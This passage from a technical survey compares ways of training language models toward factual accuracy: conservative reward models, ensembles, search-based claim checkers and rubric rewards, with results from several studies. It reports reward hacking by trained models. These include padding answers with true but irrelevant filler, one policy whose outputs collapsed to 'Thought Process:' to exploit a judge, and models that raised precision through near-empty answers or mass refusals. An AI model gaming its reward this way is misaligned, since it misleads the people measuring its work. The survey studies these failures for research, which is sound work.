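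No method in *RewardUQ* was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The predicted preference probabilities were fairly accurate on average, but an average over ordinary prompts can hide overconfidence about rare subjects. The comparison also didn't include reinforcement learning.

Developers could make ensemble members differ by training them with different labels for unfamiliar examples. For instance, one reward model could default to a score of 1 on unfamiliar claims and another to 0, like the models Kang and colleagues trained on short answers. The two should give similar scores to familiar claims and different scores to unfamiliar ones, so the gap between their scores would measure unfamiliarity directly. Nobody has trained a policy this way.

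### Penalties compared with conservative training data

The methods need different resources and catch different errors:

| Method | What it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble penalty | Several reward models, ideally pretrained separately | Overestimates by only some members | Defaults and biases that all members share |
| Penalty for unusual answers | Prompts and sampled answers, but no new labels | High scores for text unlike the original model's | False claims in ordinary wording |
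| Conservative training data | Fact-checked answers from the model that will be trained | High default scores for unfamiliar claims | Common misconceptions and errors that appear as the policy changes |

Conservative training data can correct a shared default because the fact-checker provides outside evidence, which disagreement between models does not. The penalties can add the margin of safety that Kang and colleagues' method lacks. An ensemble of conservative reward models would combine the two. All its members would agree that guesses about Hacker's awards are probably false, so their agreement would do no harm, and a penalty for disagreement could catch errors that only one member makes. The members could share the same 10,000 labeled answers, so the only added expense would be computing.

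Hahami and colleagues' formula could also work with a single reward model. If the model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, the reward is 2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, as with the ten models that split eight to two. At $\beta=1$ the claim scores −1.42, so the policy would leave it out even if every other reward model also gave it 80%.

But this just holds every claim to a stricter standard, with the same effect on which claims are included as raising the penalty for a false claim from 3 to about 44. The policy would also drop familiar claims that the reward model considers 90% likely to be true, and with a default of 0.97 it would still include guesses. Conservative training data instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar claims and leaves most familiar ones unchanged.

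## Rewards from checking claims against sources

An ordinary reward model has to judge a claim about Eric Hacker's award from what it learned in training. Conservative training data, pessimistic objectives and ensembles only change how it scores claims that this knowledge can't settle. A checker with a search engine can look up the award. If it finds an article that lists Hacker as Pitcher of the Week, it can reject the claim that he was Pitcher of the Year. The policy then loses reward for a mistake that neither it nor the reward model could have detected alone.

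Researchers first used such checkers only before training. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled answers from a model, scored them with FActScore, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair. FLAME, a 2024 method that Amatya and colleagues describe, also changed the SFT stage. On prompts that ask for facts, the model trained on its own answers, because answers from elsewhere might contain facts it hadn't learned. Checking speed hardly matters for these methods, since each answer needs checking only once. But the stored answers become less typical of the policy as it changes, and new kinds of false claims that appear during training go unchecked.

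### Why checking became fast enough

In 2024, Kang and colleagues judged FActScore too slow and expensive to supply the reward during reinforcement learning. They also expected reinforcement learning to need far more scored answers than the 10,000 they had labeled for each reward model.

Both obstacles soon shrank. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and the University of Washington, used VeriScore, a checker that extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence with Google Search. The original program took about two minutes per answer because it ran most steps one at a time. The researchers cut this to less than five seconds by sending all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor together, running the searches in parallel and judging the claims in batches.

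Their reinforcement learning run was also small, with four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, or 16,000 answers, compared with two million for each of Ziegler and colleagues' policies in 2019. Checking them one after another would take about 22 days at the original speed and 22 hours at the new one. A preparatory SFT stage required checks on another 30,000 answers, but those could run before training. Learning a reward model from 10,000 labeled answers therefore saves fewer checks than Kang and colleagues expected.

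Live checking still takes a lot of computation. The checker ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as the researchers used to update the policy, which had only eight billion parameters. If the training answers contained about 40 claims each, like the trained model's test answers, the run needed evidence for about 640,000 claims. *EAVer* (2026) uses a checker that groups related claims and reuses evidence it has already found to reduce this computation. A learned reward model is still much faster. Li and colleagues' training steps took less than a fifth as long with one as with FActScore.

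### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues wanted to train a model that reasons before it answers, because existing reasoning models made more false claims than similar models without this training. For an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, they used the reward

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B.$$

The fraction is close to factual precision. Its extra 1 avoids division by zero and also lowers the score of very short answers, since a single true claim scores 0.5 while ten true claims score 0.91. The logarithm rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less. $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

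The researchers added the comparison with a reference answer after an early model scored well on the other two terms without properly answering questions. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, said details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

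The arithmetic explains why a policy would do this. Suppose every specific claim it could make about a person has a 20% chance of being true. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring of +2 and −3, each claim costs 2 points on average, so the policy should make none. Under the precision term, $T$ such claims earn an average of

$$\frac{0.2\,T}{T+1},$$

which is 0.10 for one claim and 0.18 for ten, while an answer without claims earns 0. Saying nothing never pays. The policy does better by guessing, and better still by adding safe statements about a related subject.

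The main experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B and averaged results over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's:

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
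| Precision and comparison ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main results, a drop of 23.1 percentage points in unsupported claims and a 23% increase in supported claims per answer, come from the version with $\lambda=0$, which switches off the detail term. The version rewarded only for precision and detail had the highest precision and made 63% more supported claims than the original model. However, its extra claims were mostly true but often irrelevant, and GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers nearly two thirds of the time.

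The detail term also lowers the standard for including a claim. If an answer has 30 claims and 20 are supported, another claim raises the precision term on average only if it is more than 65% likely to be true. Adding the detail term with $\lambda=0.1$ lowers this threshold to about 56%. Developers who care more about errors than omissions therefore have a reason to keep $\lambda$ small.

Checking answers during training was only one cause of the improvement. A model trained with DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% from online training. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the online-trained model. But online training on precision alone scored only 43.5% on this measure, so much of the difference probably came from rewarding answers that compared well with a reference answer.

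### A single verdict on the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced graded rewards with a binary one, which is 0 if any part of an answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. They collected up to ten web pages per prompt before training, so no live search was needed, and discarded prompts with fewer than three documents. During training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the whole answer with the most relevant passages in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This was two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

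They argue that a yes-or-no reward has fewer side effects than a graded one, and the theory offers some support. Like DPO's ideal policy, the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights the original model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.003$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{333}$ relative to an answer with a reward of 0, so the ideal policy is practically the original model with all the failed answers removed. The answers that pass keep their relative probabilities, which preserves the original model's tendencies in style and relevance. A graded reward also favors some passing answers over others, such as those with more trivial true claims.

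The weakness of this reward is that adding a claim can only lower its expected value. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time, and one with 30 passes about 21% of the time. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from giving brief answers. In one test with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

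The results for two Qwen3 models were:

| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (original) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| 8B | Graded (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B | Yes or no | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| 4B | None (original) | 66.2% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| 4B | Graded (VeriScore) | 46.9% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| 4B | Yes or no | 37.7% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

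AlpacaEval, one of the ten general scores, uses a language model to judge the quality of answers to ordinary requests. In biographies, the larger model trained with the yes-or-no reward mostly dropped claims that were wrong. It made 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.6 compared with 8.8).

On short questions, "I don't know" does not contradict the sources, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. In one test, the trained 8B model declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

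The advantage over graded rewards is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers describe no quality term in their graded reward, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that precision alone makes answers less helpful. The researchers also planned to stop training when any general score fell by more than 10%, but this rule evidently didn't prevent the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from falling by 23% with the graded reward. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of reward and got clear gains with Llama 3.1 8B but almost none with Qwen3-4B and 8B.

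In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) from Xiaomi and Peking University found little difference between graded and yes-or-no rewards. They gave an answer 1 point if reference documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, and subtracted up to 0.2 for giving little information. The policy never saw the documents for questions it had to answer from memory. The researchers created these questions from trivia questions that Xiaomi's MiMo-7B model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. Such questions are useful because the policy can produce both good and bad answers to them.

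On biographies, the supported share of their Qwen3-4B model's claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, which implies that supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. On LongFact, a set of broader questions, supported claims fell from about 20 to 14. Rewarding the policy for making as many claims as the original model restored some length but gave the lowest accuracy of the penalties they tried. The researchers concluded that developers have to choose between accuracy and detail according to the application.

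Researchers at Meta and Xiaomi have published detailed methods for rewarding factual accuracy, but they tested these methods on open models with at most eight billion parameters. They don't describe how either company trains its public assistants.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Counting supported claims gives the name of a person's primary school as much credit as the reason they are famous. In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues, a team including several of the same Xiaomi and Peking University researchers, proposed a more specific measure of detail in *From Refuse to Richness*. They gave every question a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. A rubric for Hacker might require the answer to say that he was a baseball pitcher but treat his awards as optional.

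GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric for every question, and a third model merged the two, keeping at most 25 points. Required points together are worth 0.8, divided equally. Optional points are worth another 0.2, but only count once the answer covers all the required ones. The preferred reward combines this coverage score $C$ with two yes-or-no judgments:

$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,B.$$

$G$ is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer. The researchers trained on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document to consult. Averaged over four sets of factual prompts, the results were:

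| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (original) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support only ($G$) | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage only ($C$) | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None (original) | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
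| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support only ($G$) | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Coverage only ($C$) | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Rewarding only full support made answers more reliable but less complete, and rewarding only coverage did the reverse. The combined reward improved both measures on both models. It also raised creative writing scores, while rewarding only support cut Qwen's win rate there from 20.8% to 10.8%. This drop is hard to reconcile with Chen, Asai and colleagues' finding that a yes-or-no reward has few side effects. One difference is that the rubric study's $G$ requires support for every factual sentence, while their reward requires only that nothing in the answer contradict the documents.

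The combined reward has a weakness when an answer is likely to contain an error anyway. Suppose a rubric has ten required points. Covering one more adds $0.4\times0.08=0.032$ to the reward, but an unsupported sentence loses 0.5 if the answer would otherwise have been fully supported. If $g$ is the chance that the rest of the answer is fully supported, covering the point pays when the chance of adding an unsupported sentence is below

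$$\frac{0.032}{0.5\,g}=\frac{0.064}{g}.$$

The limit is 6.4% when the rest of the answer is certain to pass and 32% when it has a 20% chance of passing. If that chance is 5%, the policy gains from covering the point even with an invented claim.

This may help explain the poor results on biographies written from memory, the setting closest to Kang and colleagues' experiments. About 10% of the original Qwen model's biographies were fully supported, but after training with any of the rewards, fewer than 1% were. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to gaps in the models' knowledge, but that doesn't fully explain them, because a model can leave out what it doesn't know. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, and if all of them contain an unsupported sentence, $G$ is 0 for each and the policy learns nothing from them. A reward for each claim, like Kang and colleagues', would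 still favor the answer with fewer errors.

### When the sources don't settle a claim

A checker also needs a default score for claims that the retrieved documents neither support nor contradict. Suppose the search finds several pages about Hacker's career but none that mentions an award. VeriScore would treat an invented award as unsupported, the same as a false claim, and effectively score it 0. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept the claim and score it 1.

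This choice affects many claims. Li and colleagues checked claims for their 14-billion-parameter model against Wikipedia, which neither supported nor contradicted about 17% of them, more than four times as many as it contradicted. A checker that accepts all such claims overestimates rewards much as a standard reward model does, and mostly for obscure subjects. A policy could learn to invent details that documents seldom mention, such as minor awards or private motives.

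Chen, Asai and colleagues partly guarded against this by discarding prompts with fewer than three documents. But they found the documents by searching with an existing answer to the prompt, so the documents may not cover other claims the policy makes later. Even so, the policy can't have relied mainly on inventing claims that nobody could contradict, because the final evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors and these became much less common.

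A checker that requires support is conservative, but it also rejects true claims that the search fails to confirm. In a human audit by Amatya and colleagues, about a third of VeriScore's rejections were mistaken. A policy trained with such a checker will tend to favor facts that many websites repeat over equally true facts from a local newspaper archive. Amatya and colleagues also ran VeriScore twice on the same answers. It extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time, so an answer's reward depends partly on chance.

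A language model can misjudge even good evidence. In a survey of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based checkers lean toward accepting answers. On one set of math problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A policy can also learn to exploit these errors. In one training run, a judge tended to accept text that sounded like the start of an explanation, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study from the survey, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a stronger model's. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, so the rates may differ for factual claims checked against retrieved documents.

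The strictness of the judge may matter as much as the form of the reward. Wang and colleagues (2025) got better results with rewards from the open model GPT-OSS-120B than with rewards from Google's Gemini Flash. They thought GPT-OSS worked better because it was stricter, even though it sometimes made things up.

### Where learned reward models still make sense

Search can't help when no accessible source contains the answer, a point Kang and colleagues made in favor of learned reward models. A company might also want a model to write about its unpublished research, or a hospital about its patients, without sending every draft to an outside search engine. Checking drafts against internal documents would keep them private, but would work only for facts the documents contain. A learned reward model can run entirely on the organization's own computers and needs checked labels only for its training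 data.

Other qualities of a long answer cannot be checked against a source. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenGenAlign* that people judge such answers subjectively, so a reward model has to learn their preferences. They collected 33,000 pairs of answers to tasks that supply a text, such as summarizing a news article. OpenAI's o3 model chose the better answer in each pair, considering invented content, completeness, wordiness and citations. Its choices matched those of human annotators 81% of the time.

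A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with o3's choice on 85.9% of new pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model tested. PPO with the new reward model produced an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy whose answers o3 preferred to the original model's 87.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for PPO with the existing reward model. Part of this advantage may reflect o3's preferences, since o3 both labeled the training pairs and judged the final answers. The reward models could read the source text, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would judge a biography without a source.

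Developers could have a checker score the claims that its documents settle and leave the rest to a conservative reward model, instead of giving them all 0 or 1. If a search found nothing about Hacker's awards, the reward model could still give a high score to a detail it learned in pretraining and a low score to a guess. The reward model's training data should then contain many reliably labeled claims that the documents don't settle, and people would probably have to look beyond those documents to label them.

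## Whether the trained models' long answers are more reliable

Studies of factual training usually report the share of true claims in a model's answers. Readers also need an answer to cover what they asked about and to make clear what it leaves out, and a model can raise its share of true claims by getting worse at either.

### The parts of reliability

Five measures together describe how reliable a long answer is:

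- Factual precision is the share of its claims that evidence supports.
- The number of supported claims shows how much correct information it gives.
- Coverage is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that it includes.
- Relevance is the share of its claims that address the question.
- Honest statement of doubt means telling the reader where the model lacks information.

Suppose a good biography of Eric Hacker should contain ten facts. Five possible answers would score as follows:

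| Answer | Precision | Supported claims | Coverage | Relevance | Admits a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that he was a pitcher | 100% | 1 | 10% | 100% | No |
| The same, plus nine true claims about the rules of baseball | 100% | 10 | 10% | 10% | No |
| Eight of the ten facts, plus four false claims about him | 67% | 8 | 80% | 100% | No |
| Six of the ten facts | 100% | 6 | 60% | 100% | No |
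| Six of the ten facts, and a note that the model doesn't know his awards | 100% | 6 | 60% | 100% | Yes |

Precision can't distinguish four of these answers, and counting supported claims puts the padded one at the top.

Coverage is the hardest to measure because someone has to decide what belongs in the answer. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract a list of facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate how relevant and how central each one is. If $w_k$ is the resulting weight of fact $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the answer includes that fact and 0 if not, weighted coverage is

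$$\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

If Hacker being a pitcher has a weight of 1 and the other nine facts each have a weight of 0.5, the one-claim answer covers 18% instead of 10%.

Longer answers don't necessarily cover much more. On LongFact, with all facts weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini's coverage was only slightly higher (44.4% versus 42.6%), and its precision was ten points lower. Only three of the six models Jafari and colleagues tested did better on precision than on coverage on LongFact, although they conclude that models do better on precision. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes the broader objection that a flat list of facts can't capture whether an answer puts them in the right order or groups them sensibly.

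### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues carried out an independent check of factual training in October 2026. They repeated five published methods:

- FLAME uses DPO on pairs of answers, ranking the pairs on factual prompts by precision.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and trains on those labels.
- KnowRL uses GRPO on short questions, with rewards for correct answers, refusals and accurate reasoning.
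- FactGRPO is their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which rewards precision, detail and doing better than a reference answer.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a short question, puts the estimate in the prompt and trains with PPO.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method under its original conditions, and they did not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training did, compared with 5.6 points in the original paper. But a judge preferred its answers to those from ordinary training only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model improved on its starting model, but a smaller model that Amatya and colleagues retrained got worse, possibly because they left out the general-purpose data that the original method mixes in. FAITH, without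 its retrieval stage, gained 0.3 points instead of the published 1.2.

KnowRL's released model matched its published gain, with accuracy on obscure short questions rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this accuracy excludes refusals, and the trained model refused 93% of the questions. It answered two of the 500 questions correctly, compared with nine before training.

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA, and gave the resulting models the same prompts and the same checkers. VeriScore compared each claim with ten web search results, and a language model removed claims that didn't address the prompt. The results for 490 biographies were:

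| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Supported and relevant claims | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 10.6 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 9.7 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 10.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 10.0 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 9.0 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.4 | 0.036 |

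The combined score is the average over all biographies of

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{20}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the number of supported and relevant claims and $P$ is precision after the relevance filter.

On this score, only FactGRPO was significantly better than the original model, by 0.017. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the target from 20 claims to 23. FAITH had the highest precision because it wrote almost nothing. On general factual prompts, no method significantly improved on the original model.

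These results count against the published claims, but they don't prove that the methods can't work. FactGRPO had only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and its average reward barely rose. FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers to factual prompts, but here those answers came from Llama 2 70B. Amatya and colleagues also ran the training for each method only once. The results also depended on the evidence used. When they checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the original model's.

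None of the five methods uses a conservative reward model, but their failures are relevant because any reward based on counting true claims can go wrong in similar ways.

### Filler claims and short answers

Amatya and colleagues define a filler claim as one that is supported but irrelevant. When they asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it might have no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer earned 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. Ten claims about Suarez, three of them true, would have earned 0.27, plus at most 0.1 for beating the reference answer. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67.

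The reward favors filler, but training doesn't seem to have made filler more common in these biographies. The relevance filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the original model's output and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. Experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues are better evidence that a policy learns to exploit such a reward, because their fully trained model scored higher on precision and detail while a judge rated its answers worse.

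A conservative reward model wouldn't remove this incentive and could strengthen it. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring, a familiar filler claim gets about +2. A guess about Hacker's awards gets +1 from a reward model with a default of 0.8 and −1.5 from one with a default of 0.3. If the policy has room for one more sentence, the more conservative model increases the advantage of filler over guessing from about 1 point to about 3.5.

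Changing which claims count could help. *Core* (2024) warns that models can raise their precision with vague claims or by repeating the claims most likely to be true, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) checks each sentence against the question alone and gives no credit if the question already supports it. This would catch "*The Whales of August* is a story", but not a true, off-topic statement about garden design, which would need a separate relevance test.

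Changing the form of the reward isn't enough. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that the documents didn't contradict, it learned to make true but less relevant statements. With a factuality rating from 0 to 10 as the reward, the model learned the style that the judge preferred.

Supervised training on short answers cut FAITH's biographies from an average of 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning did not restore the length. The scores of such short answers depend on how answers without claims are counted. On general factual prompts, FAITH's precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

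Amatya and colleagues also scored each method's answers with every method's reward. Only the FactAlign and FactGRPO rewards gave their own method's answers the highest scores, and FactGRPO's did so only because the other models' answers lacked the format it requires. FLAME's reward gave the original model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own answers. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards gave FLAME's answers higher scores than the original model's, although FLAME did no better on the benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the researchers adjusted most of the scores for length, which the methods don't do during training. Still, a reward that doesn't give its own method's answers higher scores is unlikely to explain any improvement in them.

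### How much of a gain is omission

A reward model that gives unfamiliar claims a low score by default should make answers shorter and more precise. Whether that helps depends on how many true claims the policy drops along with the false ones. Kang and colleagues found no loss of true claims in one-sentence answers, but longer answers contain more true claims that could be dropped.

Two studies that rewarded models with live checkers report enough to calculate the losses. Both used yes-or-no rewards, which fail an answer for a single error. The last column applies Kang and colleagues' scoring to the change in each model's answers:

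| Study | Model and task | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | +48.2 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | +32.3 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | +21.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | −6.4 |
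| Wang and colleagues (2025) | MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | −4.0 |

On biographies, where the original models were mostly wrong, nearly all the claims that training removed were unsupported. On LongFact, 85% to 90% of the original models' claims were already supported, and training removed two to three supported claims for every unsupported one. Precision still rose, from 89.9% to 97.3% for Qwen. A reader who weighs true and false claims the way Kang and colleagues' scoring does would have been better off with the original answers.

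A conservative reward model should do less damage to mostly accurate answers because it can give a doubtful claim a low score without penalizing the rest of the answer. However, a low default score would still do harm if most of the model's unfamiliar claims were true.

These totals also don't show which claims disappeared. Qwen gained supported claims on biographies, for example, but it may have dropped some true claims and added others. To find out, researchers would have to match the claims in answers from before and after training and check the ones that were dropped.

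Shorter answers can also be more precise without any judgment about which claims are true. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had models write answers, removed some of the claims and trained the models on what was left. In one version they used a small classifier on the model's internal activations to decide which claims to keep. In another they kept claims at random. They limited all the versions to the same number of claims per training answer. The results for biographies were:

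| Model | Original precision | Random claims kept | Claims the classifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29.6% | 53.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 25.5% | 43.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 42.2% | 65.9% |

Keeping a random selection of claims produced between 31% and 51% of the total gain. The models learned to write much shorter answers (from 63 claims to about 12 for Mistral) and to decline more often, and both changes probably raised precision. Researchers who compare a trained model only with the original model's long answers will credit the reward for improvements that come from brevity alone.

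### Telling readers what is missing

A reader who sees no awards in Hacker's biography might conclude that he won none. Kang and colleagues' scoring doesn't reward the policy for preventing this. A statement of uncertainty about his awards scores 0, the same as leaving them out. If the claim splitter treated that statement as a claim, the answer would lose 3 points because Wikipedia wouldn't support it. In the three answers that Kang and colleagues published, the policy became vaguer about unfamiliar films and shows without expressing any uncertainty.

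Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their trained models sometimes express uncertainty about particular people or facts. The reward permits this but doesn't require it, so the behavior depends on tendencies the model had before this training.

The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues (2025) trained refused about 30% of biography requests. These refusals are honest, but they make the reported share of biographies with no errors misleading, because each refusal counts as one. That share rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, although only about 14% of requests produced an actual biography without errors.

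Wang and colleagues also found that this caution can depend on the prompt. They trained a model with instructions to answer "I don't know" on half the prompts. When they tested it without the instructions, it recognized none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend keeping such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

Measuring a model's honesty requires establishing which facts are known to it. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty in long answers, separately measures how often a model gets known facts right and how often it expresses uncertainty about unknown ones. Both measures are necessary because a model that hedged every claim would do well on the unknown facts but make the known ones less useful.

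### New topics and general helpfulness

Gains from factual training seem to carry over to new topics when the task stays similar. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on questions generated by a language model, and precision rose by 19 to 33 points on each of six test sets. A judge preferred the trained model's answers on five of the six. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, gains carried over between biographies, plots and medical terms, although training on the same kind of topic worked better.

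The models have more trouble when the answer format differs from the one they trained on. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, KnowRL and FAITH had trained on short questions, and on long biographies one made more unsupported claims and the other gave one-word answers. FactGRPO trained on long answers, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Oddly, it also declined more of the TruthfulQA questions (37%, up from 11%) but fewer of a set of much more obscure questions (41%, down from 81%). The model already had nearly these scores before reinforcement learning began, so the preparatory supervised training caused the changes, not the reward.

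There is no direct evidence on whether conservative reward models transfer to new kinds of prompts, because Kang and colleagues tested each one on the kind it had trained on. A reward model that learned a low default from invented birthplaces and awards might not apply it to invented drug interactions. The experiments on fictional people suggest that defaults differ between kinds of claim, which would make this failure more likely. Developers would probably need checked answers from every area where they want the model to be cautious.

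### Checking the automatic judges

Nearly all these results rely on automatic checkers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people check the results, because of the cost, and that a model trained against one checker may adapt to that checker's quirks. For the final evaluation they used a different version of VeriScore from the one used in training, but both have the same basic design.

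Where the two human labelers in the audit by Amatya and colleagues agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. If these rates hold generally, a measured precision of $p$ corresponds to an actual precision of

$$0.97p+0.35(1-p)=0.35+0.62p.$$

With this correction, the original model's 35% on biographies would be about 57%, and a measured gain of 10 points would be a real gain of about 6. The correction is rough because the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the error rates may differ between models. The relevance filter was less reliable. Only 55% of its removals were correct, so it probably overstates the amount of filler.

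Human judgments are also imperfect. The two labelers agreed on 78% of claims, and they judged only whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a language model with fact-checking tools agreed with the known answers on long factual responses more often than human annotators did. But changing the prompt alone raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78%. The choice of model also matters. When Amatya and colleagues regraded the TruthfulQA answers with a different language model, up to a third of the labels changed, although the large drops for FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

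The main cause of checkers' errors depends on how easy the evidence is to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 62 errors on claims with easily found evidence. In 56 of them, the checker had all the necessary evidence and still reached the wrong verdict. On AVeriTeC, a harder set of real-world claims, missing evidence accounted for 65 errors and misjudgment for 20. Obscure biographies probably resemble the harder set, so a better language model would fix only some of the errors in checking them.

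Automatic measures of coverage have similar limits. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), automatic judgments of whether the measures had worked correctly agreed with human judgments 81.3% of the time. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) uses a simple test for superficial judging, which adds stock phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. These phrases add no facts, so a sound measure should give a summary the same score with or without them.

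### A fair test of conservative reward models

The comparison by Kang and colleagues held the starting policy and training settings fixed, and a new test should do the same. It should compare at least five versions of a current model:

1. The original model, with no factual training.
2. A model fine-tuned on its own answers after a checker has removed the false claims.
3. A policy trained with a standard reward model.
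4. A policy trained with a conservative reward model.
5. A policy that gets its reward directly from a checker with search.

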